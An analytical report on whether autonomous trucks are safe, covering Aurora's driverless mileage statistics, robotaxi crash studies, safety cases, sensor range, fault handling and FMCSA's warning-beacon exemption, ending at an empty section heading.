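- In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the rules for minor crashes, so that companies need not report one that hurt nobody and probably caused less than $1,000 of damage. Nearly all of Aurora's driverless miles came after the change.

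These limits affect minor crashes most. A crash that kills someone or sends them to hospital also brings police and usually reporters, so a company would find it very hard to leave out. The federal count of scrapes and minor rear-end collisions is probably too low, but it is still broader than a count of attributed collisions.

The human rate of about 1.5 police-reported crashes per million truck miles includes crashes that other people caused. A fair comparison would count every Aurora crash serious enough for a police report, including those in which someone else hit its truck. Comparing the human rate with zero collisions attributed to Aurora makes the automated fleet look better than the evidence warrants.

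### What 440,000 clean miles can show

Suppose a fleet has a true crash rate of *r* per mile and drives *N* miles. If crashes happen independently and the rate stays constant, the chance of having none is

P(0) = e^(−*rN*)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *r*:

*r* = ln(20)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With *N* = 440,000 miles, it gives about 6.8 crashes per million miles. A fleet with a higher crash rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record, so the record is decent evidence against such rates. But human drivers average about 1.5 crashes per million miles, so the record can't rule out that Aurora's trucks crash four times as often as human-driven ones.

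The 6.8 is only the upper limit of what the data can't rule out, so it doesn't mean the trucks are probably that dangerous. A true rate of zero fits the record even better. The data can't distinguish a truck that is much safer than a human driver from one that is noticeably worse.

It may be more intuitive to ask how often ordinary human truckers would have produced the same record by luck:

| Crashes counted | Assumed human rate per million miles | Expected in 440,000 miles | Chance of none |
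|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reported crashes | 1.52 | 0.67 | 51% |
| Only crashes that the truck set off | 0.84 | 0.37 | 69% |
| Same, on easy freeway routes | 0.42 | 0.18 | 83% |

The second row assumes that trucks set off 55% of crashes, as in the causation study, though that study covered only crashes that injured or killed someone. The third row halves the rate again, which is a guess at the effect of good roads and good weather. Under the assumptions that best match Aurora's claim, average human truckers would have a clean record over this distance about five times out of six.

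Aurora's claim presumably covers minor scrapes too. Including them in the count for human truckers would raise the expected number of crashes and make Aurora's clean record more impressive.

To show that it at least matched the human average, a fleet would have to drive about 2 million miles (3 divided by 1.52 per million) without a police-reportable crash. Aurora could cover that distance quickly with a larger fleet. However, even a very good fleet will probably have a crash or two over that distance, if only because other drivers hit its trucks. A fleet with half the human crash rate would have only about a 22% chance of driving 2 million miles without a crash.

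The same calculation works for a fleet that has had crashes, but the mileage needed is higher. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one crash, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. A fleet with three police-reportable crashes would need about 5.1 million miles to show with the same confidence that its rate was below the human average.

### Fatal crashes

Fatal crashes require far more miles. Take an illustrative human rate of 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, slightly below the national figure for 2022. The rule of three then requires

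3 / (1.5 per 100 million miles) = 200 million miles

without a single fatal crash. That is about 450 times as far as Aurora's trucks had driven by June 2026. Over 440,000 miles, average human truckers would have a 99.3% chance of causing or being involved in no fatal crash, so the absence of deaths so far is almost no evidence either way.

A fleet could reach 200 million miles within a few years if it grew as planned. Aurora expected to end 2026 with more than 200 driverless trucks. At 225,000 miles a year each, 200 trucks would cover 45 million miles a year and reach 200 million in about four and a half years. FleetOwner reported that Roush, which fits Aurora's equipment to trucks, was aiming to equip trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. A thousand trucks, each driving the same annual mileage, would reach 200 million miles in less than a year.

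These projections depend on trucks that may arrive late. After Aurora's shares fell 13%, Bleichmar Fonti & Auld, a law firm that represents investors, announced in November that it was investigating whether Aurora had misrepresented production delays (*AUR Loss Alert*, 2026). Law firms publish such notices to find clients, so this one doesn't establish that Aurora misled anyone, but it is a reason to treat the 200-truck target as uncertain.

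Even 200 million miles would show only that the fleet was no worse than the human average. Showing that it is better takes many more miles, because the gap between its crash count and the number expected at the human rate has to be large enough to stand out from chance. The last two rows below give the distance a fleet with the stated true rate would have to drive to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that its rate is below the human average.

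| What the fleet has to show | Police-reported crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human, with zero crashes | 2 million miles | 200 million miles |
| Better than human, if its true rate is half as high | 13 million miles | 1.3 billion miles |
| Better than human, if its true rate is 20% lower | 94 million miles | 9.6 billion miles |

Road data could fairly soon show whether automated trucks have half as many police-reportable crashes as human-driven ones. Detecting a 20% reduction in fatal crashes would take far longer, more than two centuries with 200 trucks.

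A bad result could come much sooner. A fatal crash within a fleet's first 5 million miles would be worrying, since average human truckers have about a 7% chance of one over that distance. It wouldn't prove that the trucks are less safe than human drivers, because another driver may have caused the crash. Investigators would learn more from working out why the crash happened than from the change in the fleet's crash rate.

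### Software changes and easy routes

All of these calculations assume a constant crash rate. That assumption is tolerable for human drivers over a year or two, because human driving changes slowly. It is less safe for an automated fleet, whose driving system can change overnight, and Aurora changed its system repeatedly while accumulating these miles.

The software released around the start of 2026 allowed driverless trips in rain, fog and heavy wind, according to Aurora's *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. In May, Aurora described a further release that would handle heavier rain and more complicated roadworks. Much of the hardware also changed with the trucks launched in July, which have a new computer, better sensor cleaning and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) with a range of one kilometre. These trucks are International tractors, whereas Aurora's first driverless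 trucks came from PACCAR.

Strictly speaking, the 440,000 miles are evidence about a truck that Aurora is replacing. If only the 70,000 miles from April to June counted as evidence about the latest version, the upper limit from the rule of three would rise from 6.8 to 43 crashes per million miles. The mileage count would restart at zero for the July trucks.

That is too strict, because most of the code presumably carries over between versions, and developers test each release on situations that earlier versions handled correctly. A new version is probably at least as good as the old one in familiar conditions, though this depends on the developer's testing. An update that fixes one problem can also introduce another, and every truck in the fleet then has the same fault. If the new software misread a certain kind of lane marking, several trucks might crash at the same roadworks within days.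 The formula assumes that crashes are independent, so it understates how much a short clean record could miss.

A separate problem is that Aurora's driverless miles come disproportionately from conditions in which human drivers also crash less. The trucks have run mainly on Texas freeways, including the 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso that Aurora opened in October 2025, and for much of that year they did not drive in bad weather.

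These miles, however many there are, also provide little evidence about harder conditions. If 5% of the 440,000 miles were in rain, for instance, that would be 22,000 miles. Having no crashes over that distance would rule out only rates above about 136 crashes per million miles, roughly 90 times the human average for all conditions.

Expanding into harder driving can raise the crash rate even if the software doesn't get worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a truck has 0.5 crashes per million miles in easy conditions and 5 in hard ones. If the share of its miles driven in hard conditions rises from 5% to 20%, its average rises from about 0.7 crashes per million miles to 1.4. If human truckers average 1.4, a fleet of these trucks would go from looking twice as safe as them to looking about equally safe.

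Aurora is making this kind of change. In May 2026 it expected most of its revenue for the year to come from trips between customers' own facilities, which involve more local roads and yards than trips between terminals beside a freeway. It had also begun supervised tests of weigh stations and truck-stop fuelling. It opened the Dallas–Laredo route to driverless trucks within six weeks of its first supervised runs there. This quick launch may mean that the system copes well with unfamiliar freeways, as Aurora argues, but six weeks is too short to cover a full year's weather or many of the road's rare events.

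More detailed reporting would help more than a larger mileage total. If Aurora published its miles by software version, road type, weather and who was in the cab, along with every police-reportable crash, outsiders could compare each category with human truckers driving in similar conditions. Each category would include few miles at first, so the data couldn't rule out a high crash rate. A fleet of a few hundred trucks would drive enough miles to lower the highest plausible crash rate for ordinary freeway driving within months, but doing the same for fog, ice and complicated roadworks would take much longer.

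## Robotaxi crash studies and what they show about trucks

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, have driven many more miles without a human driver than automated trucks have. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, about 600 times Aurora's total. That is enough to measure crash rates with some precision. But most of those miles were in passenger cars on city streets, so the studies are only indirect evidence about trucks.

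### The IIHS study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. It excluded interstates and freeways from both totals because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

Data on human drivers' crashes came from state databases of police reports, and data on Waymo's crashes came from the Standing General Order files. At the time, those files included almost any contact, however slight, so a raw count would have made the robotaxis look far worse than they were. The authors merged duplicate reports, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, happened under manual driving, or weren't really crashes.

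That left 736 incidents with a usable description, from all the companies in the files. For each one, the three authors judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the vehicle had no costly sensors and no company name on its side. They always counted a crash in which an airbag deployed. They usually didn't count one in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene. At least two authors had to agree on each case, and all three discussed the rest.

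They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups as police-reportable. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

| City | Driverless Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
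|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The Austin result means very little. Average human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had two.

The authors may have misjudged which crashes people would report. They judged 308 driverless Waymo incidents too minor to count. They would have to be wrong about 45% of those to bring Waymo's total up to the roughly 203 police-reportable crashes expected at the human rate. That seems unlikely, because among all the incidents they judged too minor, only 16% of the reports mentioned any police involvement. Adding 16% of the 308 to Waymo's total would still leave its rate 44% below the human one.

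### Waymo's own comparisons

In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison of its robotaxis with human drivers over 56.7 million miles (Kusano and colleagues, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*). They sorted crashes into eleven types and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo now applies much the same method to all 271.3 million miles. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. It gives no separate figure for deaths, because even this distance is too short to detect a difference.

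Unlike IIHS, Waymo raises its human benchmark to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The weighting has a large effect in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS's is 1.27. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure is 4.56, which is still 3.6 times as high as IIHS's. Removing the same correction in the other cities makes Waymo's figure 1.33 in Phoenix, identical to IIHS's, and 1.69 in Los Angeles, compared with 1.73 for IIHS.

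The gap in San Francisco probably exists because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city, where people crash more. IIHS's 35% is therefore probably too low for San Francisco. Waymo's 90% reduction in injury crashes there depends heavily on the weighting, but the reduction would still be about 64% against IIHS's benchmark with the correction for unreported crashes.

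Waymo's figures by crash type are more useful for thinking about trucks:

| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single-vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideswipes and other lateral contact | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |

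Almost half of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided were intersection crashes, and freeways have no ordinary intersections. Waymo had 125 rear-end, single-vehicle, lateral and secondary crashes, which are types that also happen on freeways, compared with the 364 that human drivers would have had. This 66% reduction is still large, but these crashes happened on city streets, and the reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, which are a leading worry on freeways.

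### The mix of crash types

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by examining what kinds of crashes driverless vehicles have, rather than how often they crash. Jang used a large language model to sort the companies' crash descriptions into the categories of NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes, then compared the mix of crash types in the two datasets for 2021 to 2024. Jang tried several definitions of a reportable crash and accepted only differences that held under all of them.

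Two differences held. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on the definition. So did crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. The single-vehicle result is more reliable because a separate field in the federal files shows when a vehicle hit a fixed object. No field identifies turns across a path, so that result relies on the model's classification of text that the companies wrote.

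Jang also looked at rear-end crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Driverless vehicles struck the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them from behind (a ratio of 0.121, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers as a group the ratio is 1, since every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle.

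A low ratio could mean that driverless vehicles rarely hit others or that they get hit unusually often. Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former NHTSA adviser, studied more than 200 California crashes involving vehicles from Waymo, Cruise and Zoox. In nearly half, another vehicle had hit the automated one from behind, about twice the share for human drivers, according to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025). She suspects that many of these crashes happen because of "phantom braking", in which the vehicle brakes hard for something that isn't there.

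Crash rates per mile can separate the two explanations, at least for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that its driverless cars rear-ended others 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. So Waymo's low ratio comes mainly from rarely hitting the car in front. These findings rest on few crashes, however. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times, and the confidence interval for the 40% reduction runs from 65% fewer to 3% more. Phantom braking could still have caused some of those 13 crashes.

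### Criticisms of the robotaxi evidence

Every rate comparison depends on mileage that Waymo supplies. Outsiders sometimes have to estimate even Waymo's total mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance, interpolates between the milestones that Waymo announces. Regulators therefore have good reason to collect the data, but errors in Waymo's mileage are unlikely to explain its lower crash rate. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

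The choice of benchmark is a more serious problem. As with trucks, beating an average that includes drunk drivers doesn't show that Waymo drives as well as a sober, attentive person. Waymo reports that over about 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury insurance claims than human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. That is a better benchmark because it accounts for newer safety equipment, but it still includes drunk drivers.

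Cummings used a different benchmark, ride-hail drivers. She put Waymo at about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles, against nearly 1,400 for ride-hail drivers and 224 for the average driver on roads other than interstates. Land Line quotes her as saying Waymo is "at best" on par with ride-hail drivers. Her figure for Waymo probably includes many scrapes missing from the human average, since IIHS researchers later judged 78% of such incidents too minor for a police report. Cummings gave more weight to the causes of the crashes than to the rates.

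Empty cars make injury figures look better because nobody aboard can get hurt. In the IIHS study, the driverless Waymo car had no occupants in 31 of the 64 crashes. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often crashes injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell as much as injury crashes did. The IIHS data support Waymo's reply. At most 15 of the 33 crashes with people aboard caused an injury. If all 64 crashes had caused injuries at that rate, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 61% below the human one.

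Nearly all the good results come from one company, Waymo. When Jang excluded Waymo, the rear-end ratio was 0.143, but the confidence interval widened to 0–0.45. In San Francisco, Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both companies had permission to run driverless cars in the same city, yet their records differed greatly, so Waymo's record is weak evidence about Aurora or Kodiak, which build their own systems.

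### From city cars to freeway trucks

The absence of human lapses is the robotaxi advantage that carries over best to trucks. A truck's automated driving system doesn't drink, doze or look at a phone, and it can watch several directions at once. Constant attention should lead to few single-vehicle crashes and few collisions with the car ahead. Waymo has low rates of both, and both kinds of crash matter for trucks.

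The gain for trucks would probably be smaller, because human truckers leave less room for improvement. They are much less likely than car drivers to be drunk, and they average one police-reported crash every 660,000 miles, compared with one every 250,000 for the human drivers in the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars had one every 780,000 miles. Truckers and Waymo's cars drive on roads too different for their rates to be ranked, but Waymo's 68% improvement on city motorists clearly doesn't mean that self-driving trucks would crash 68% less often than truckers.

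The robotaxi studies contain almost no evidence about high speeds. None of the 64 Waymo crashes happened on a road with a limit above 45 mph, and the Waymo car was going 45 mph or faster in only one. A car braking at 7.5 m/s² from 25 mph stops in about 8 m, while the loaded truck in the earlier example needs 94 m to stop from 65 mph. The truck's system therefore has to recognise a hazard more than ten times as far away, where its sensors pick up much less detail, and a good record on city streets doesn't show that a system can do this.

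Stopping is also a safer response for a robotaxi than for a truck. Of the 64 driverless Waymo cars, 28 were stationary just before the crash. Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless vehicle was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven ones. Waymo's crash counts include cases in which someone hit its stopped car, so they reflect this risk. But such a crash on a 25 mph street usually just dents a bumper, while someone who runs into a truck that stopped in a freeway lane because its software can't determine how to proceed may die.

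Freeway speeds make a rear impact worse, even in a moving lane. In May 2024, a speeding car hit a supervised Waymo car from behind on a Los Angeles freeway and injured both drivers, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*. Waymo put the speeding car at about 86 mph.

A robotaxi weighs roughly the same on every trip, but a tractor-trailer can weigh more than twice as much loaded as empty, which changes how it brakes and how fast it can take a curve. The trailer cuts inside the tractor's path on turns, blocks the view directly behind, and can swing around under hard braking. Cummings expects phantom braking to be far more dangerous in trucks because it could make them jackknife. A truck that braked unnecessarily exactly as often as Waymo's robotaxis might therefore cause much more harm per mile.

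Having no one on board also helps less with trucks, because most people who die in truck crashes are outside the truck. Truck fleets would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to collect evidence on deaths, and robotaxis can't supply that evidence instead, because Waymo has no fatality result either.

### Robotaxis on freeways

Waymo's freeway driving would be the most useful robotaxi evidence for judging trucks, but there is little of it. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Waymo's published comparison still excludes freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them. The freeway evidence so far concerns roadworks.

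Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that Waymo suspended freeway service in May 2026 and recalled about 4,000 robotaxis in June, after 13 incidents involving closed construction zones. Some cars had driven past signs closing a ramp. Waymo changed its system and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.

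California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). The ban will remain until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, and said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

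A crash rate would therefore exclude these incidents, though a truck entering the same closure could kill several road workers. The incidents also show that a company with a very good record on city streets can have a dangerous weakness on freeways that its first fix doesn't remove. Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, as can happen when a whole fleet shares its software. Long-haul trucks pass through roadworks all the time. Aurora's system may handle them better than Waymo's, but Waymo's city record is not evidence that it does.

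Fredly reports that California requires 500,000 test miles at each phase for heavy vehicles, ten times as many as for light ones. But 500,000 miles is only slightly more than Aurora's driverless total, so a clean record over that distance would prove little more than Aurora's record does.

### Driverless operation and the human override

The robotaxi studies are strong evidence that an automated vehicle can be safer than the average human driver with nobody aboard to take over. They make a safe driverless truck more plausible, but they don't show that any existing truck is safe without a driver. Waymo's cars also get some human help from remote assistants, who advise them in confusing situations.

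These studies can't show whether a person at the wheel would make the same cars even safer. In the IIHS study, 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes happened during supervised operation, but Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, so the supervised crash rate is unknown. Publishing the supervised miles would help, but the comparison would also have to match software and roads, because developers use supervised cars to test new software and to drive in unfamiliar places.

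## Engineering evidence: safety cases, simulations and driving tests

Developers cannot wait for hundreds of millions of miles of road data before deciding whether to take the driver out of a truck, so they rely on engineering evidence such as hazard analysis, track tests and simulated driving. Unlike crash counts, this evidence can reveal a dangerous fault before anyone gets hurt. It is much weaker at showing that no dangerous faults remain, and most of it comes from the companies that want to sell the trucks.

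### Aurora's safety case

Developers organise this evidence into a safety case, a form of argument that aviation, rail and nuclear companies used long before them. The top claim in Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), which the company published shortly before its first driverless trips, is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Engineers break this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with a test result or a document. The argument has five main branches:

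- The truck drives safely when everything is working.
- It responds safely when something breaks.
- Aurora tracks warning signs, such as a rise in hard braking, and acts on them.
- The truck can withstand cyberattacks and misuse, and responds properly after a crash.
- The company is run in a way that brings safety problems to light.

Under the first branch, Aurora begins with the operating conditions. At launch, the trucks could drive without a human only in sustained winds of up to 25 mph. Engineers then list what could go wrong in those conditions and sort the scenarios by whether they are known and whether the truck can handle them. Ice is a known danger that the system cannot handle, so Aurora keeps its trucks off icy roads. A lorry carrying wind turbine blades would have been an unknown danger if the engineers had never thought of it.

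Each known danger leads to requirements and tests. People rarely lie in traffic lanes, so Aurora stages the scene on a test track, with the person at various angles to the lane, to collect sensor data. Staff label such recordings so engineers can check whether each new version of the software still detects the person.

Aurora calls unknown dangers the core challenge. It looks for them with brainstorming, road tests and simulations, but nobody can count the ones it has missed. The word "acceptably" is another weak point, because Aurora sets a performance standard for each launch but its public report doesn't give a crash rate that the truck must stay below.

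Aurora keeps separate safety cases for supervised and driverless trucks. The supervised case includes claims about how operators are trained and whether they can control the truck, and the driverless case leaves those claims out. A law that required a safety operator would therefore add a safeguard to the driverless case, but it would also create a need for evidence that operators respond in time and rarely take over when they shouldn't.

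### Who decides that the case is complete

Aurora's own Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, makes the launch decision. If the truck fails a test, the board can order a fix, reduce the risk in some other way, or accept the risk. A completed safety case can therefore include risks that the board knowingly accepted. The release process also takes business and legal risks into account.

Outsiders have a smaller role. An advisory board that includes a former head of NHTSA and a former president of IIHS meets with Aurora every month. In 2024 the testing company TÜV SÜD spent two months auditing how Aurora finds and handles safety problems, and interviewed the chief executive and randomly chosen employees. According to Aurora, the auditors concluded that it went beyond industry guidance. But the audit covered the company's safety management, and good management doesn't guarantee that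 the trucks drive safely.

Aurora has a strong reason to be careful, since a single terrible crash could end its driverless service, as happened to Cruise. But it also has launch targets that its investors watch closely. Its safety case would be more convincing if an outside reviewer had access to the full evidence and the power to delay a launch.

Kodiak's report that its safety case was 93% complete is hard to interpret without knowing which claims remain. In a case with 1,000 claims, the remaining 70 could be about paperwork or could include the claim that the backup brakes work. Each company also writes its own claims, so a finished Kodiak case would not necessarily meet the same standard as Aurora's.

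*Kodiak publishes Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment for driverless trucks* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that Kodiak released the document in December while preparing to launch driverless highway service. NHTSA encourages developers to publish these self-assessments and suggests 12 topics to cover. Aurora's safety report is its fourth. A self-assessment explains how a company approaches safety, but outsiders would need the test results behind it to judge whether the approach worked.

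### A sensor range of one kilometre

One piece of evidence that outsiders can partly check is how far the truck can see. Ezzy (2026), in *Autonomous Trucking*, a presentation by an Aurora executive to the California Transportation Commission, gives the newest lidar a range of 1,000 m and "more than 34 seconds of planning horizon". The time available is the distance divided by the speed at which the truck and the object approach each other:

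| Situation | Closing speed | Time to cover 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|
| Truck at 65 mph, stationary object | 65 mph | 34 s |
| Truck at 75 mph, stationary object | 75 mph | 30 s |
| Truck at 65 mph, car ahead at 45 mph | 20 mph | 112 s |
| Truck at 65 mph, wrong-way car at 65 mph | 130 mph | 17 s |

The claim is right for a truck approaching a stationary object at 65 mph, Aurora's normal cruising speed. At 75 mph, which the trucks may reach while overtaking, the time is about four seconds shorter.

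With long range, a truck can recognise a blocked lane early and slow down gently, which gives the cars behind it more time to react. The loaded truck that stops in 94 m under hard braking needs about 280 m at a gentle 1.5 m/s².

But the truck has to recognise that the lane is blocked, and detection range alone doesn't establish that it can. A person 50 cm wide takes up about 0.03 degrees of the view at 1 km. If neighbouring laser beams were, for example, 0.05 degrees apart, they would be almost 90 cm apart at that distance and could miss the person. Placing an object in the correct lane is also difficult. An error of 0.2 degrees in the estimated direction of the road misplaces an object 1 km away by 3.5 m, nearly the width of a lane.

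Hills, bends and other trucks also block the view, however good the sensor is. A more useful figure would be the distance at which the system correctly identifies a tyre tread or a person lying in the truck's lane 99% of the time, at night and in rain. Even then, the software could make the wrong decision. Waymo's robotaxis drove past signs closing a freeway ramp, and a longer-range lidar would probably not have helped.

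### From a fault to a safe stop

Aurora's system constantly checks the range and quality of each sensor's signal. When dust on a sensor weakens the signal, nozzles blast the lens with air and washer fluid, which takes a fraction of a second. If the lens is still dirty, the truck can slow down to suit what it can see, and it pulls over if its view becomes too poor.

A brake fault is more serious. If the main brake controller stopped responding, the truck would fail one of the health checks that its fault management system runs continuously. The system would assess how serious the fault was, check what else was still working, and choose from responses that engineers had prepared. A backup would take over the braking. Aurora also duplicates the steering, power and computing, among other systems.

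The truck then drives, if it can, to a designated stopping place on a frontage road beside the freeway, because stopping on the shoulder would expose it to fast traffic. If the fault clears on the way, the truck continues its trip. Once it has stopped, a remote assistant has to authorize it to set off again.

Driving to a safer stopping place is also risky. If the place is two miles away and the truck slows to 45 mph, it spends 2 minutes and 40 seconds relying on its backup brakes, with no further backup if they fail. This is clearly better than stopping beside fast traffic when the fault is a minor sensor problem, but the shoulder might be safer when an electrical fault is spreading, so the truck has to diagnose the fault correctly to choose well.

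How much a backup helps depends mostly on whether the same problem can disable both systems. If *p* is the chance that one system fails on a trip, and *β* is the share of failures that disable both, the chance of losing both is roughly

*p*² + *βp*

With an illustrative *p* of 1 in 10,000, both systems fail on one trip in 100 million if their failures are independent. If 1% of failures disable both, as a software bug or a bad batch of parts could, that becomes about one trip in a million, 100 times as often. Aurora describes the risk of such a shared failure as "very small" but gives no figure.

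Backups can't fix everything. Two brake controllers presumably act on the same pads and tyres, so worn brakes would weaken both.

The health checks test for broken parts. If every sensor and computer is working but the software misidentifies an overturned trailer as a bridge, the truck may pass every check and keep driving. A safety operator could help if they noticed in time.

### Beacons instead of warning triangles

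Once a truck has stopped, federal rules give a human driver ten minutes to warn other traffic by putting out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, in front of and behind the truck. A truck with no one aboard can't do this. Waymo and Aurora asked to use flashing amber lights on the cab instead and submitted two studies, but FMCSA refused the request in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024).

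Waymo paid for the first study, which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran on a test track. Its 48 participants drove past a truck stopped on the shoulder, in the lane ahead, or on the shoulder after a curve, half of them by day and half by night. In the daytime curve test, all 12 drivers who approached a truck with triangles noticed it, compared with only 9 of the 12 who approached a truck with beacons.

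FMCSA called the beacon result significantly worse. The result is worrying because beacons should perform worst on a curve, but the sample is tiny. If both devices were equally visible and each group had different drivers, all three misses would fall in the beacon group by chance about 11% of the time.

Aurora ran the second study on a Texas freeway and recorded how the drivers of more than 7,000 passing vehicles responded to a truck on the shoulder. The drivers didn't know they were in a study, so their behaviour was more realistic than on a track. Slightly more of them responded to beacons than to triangles overall, but slightly fewer did in five of the eight combinations of road shape and lighting. Aurora tested the beacons for only 8 minutes in each combination, or about 64 minutes in total.

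Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device. Drivers may have moved over because they saw a large truck on the shoulder, in which case beacons and triangles would have seemed equally effective even if neither did anything. FMCSA made this criticism, which seems to me the most damaging because observing more passing vehicles would not fix the problem.

FMCSA changed course within a year. Its *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements Terms and Conditions* (2025) let Aurora use beacons for three months from October 10, 2025. The agency then issued further waivers, and *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026) covered the period up to October 9, 2026.

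Aurora meanwhile applied for a five-year exemption. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), it resubmitted the same two studies and reported its experience under the first waiver. It had used beacons on 34 trucks, which drove more than 500,000 miles in total, and none had a collision while stopped with its beacons on.

The beacons do nothing while a truck is moving, so the relevant measure is how long they were on, not how far the trucks drove. They were on for just under 10 hours. By the rule of three, 10 hours without a collision can't rule out a rate of one collision every 3.3 hours, which would be unacceptably high. The experience is better evidence that the lights switch on reliably than that they prevent crashes.

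FMCSA granted the exemption in October 2026. Autonomous trucking companies welcomed it, according to Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*. It took effect on October 7 and lasts until October 7, 2031, according to Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*. Any company with equivalent Level 4 trucks can use it after notifying FMCSA and showing that it meets the conditions:

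- The beacons must flash both forwards and backwards, meet a brightness standard and have a backup power supply.
- They must come on as soon as possible, and within five minutes at most.
- The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials.
- The company must report every year, and within five days of certain crashes in which the beacons were on or should have been.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents independent truckers, objected that the tests covered too narrow a range of weather, light, traffic and roads. Its president had opposed the earlier request, arguing that warning triangles keep working when electronics fail, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*. The requirement for backup power partly reduces this risk, though a fire or a rollover could still disable the lights.

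Other critics pointed out that a hill, a curve or the trailer itself can hide the cab. Even on a straight road, a triangle 100 feet behind a trailer is about 160 feet closer to approaching drivers than a beacon on the cab, which gives them 1.7 seconds more warning at 65 mph. But beacons come on almost at once, while triangles can take ten minutes to put out and may blow over.

Cruz reports that FMCSA found the beacons at least as safe as triangles, given the existing studies and the new conditions, and noted that drivers would not have to walk into traffic. That helps when someone is aboard, but it can't make a driverless truck safer. The conditions clearly improve on the vague request that FMCSA refused in 2024, but the evidence that beacons work as well as triangles has hardly changed.

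The crash reports could fill this gap. At the rate in Aurora's application, a fleet driving 45 million miles a year would have its beacons on for about 900 hours, enough to detect a serious problem. Comparing beacons with triangles would also require records of how long human-driven trucks spend stopped.

### Replaying fatal crashes

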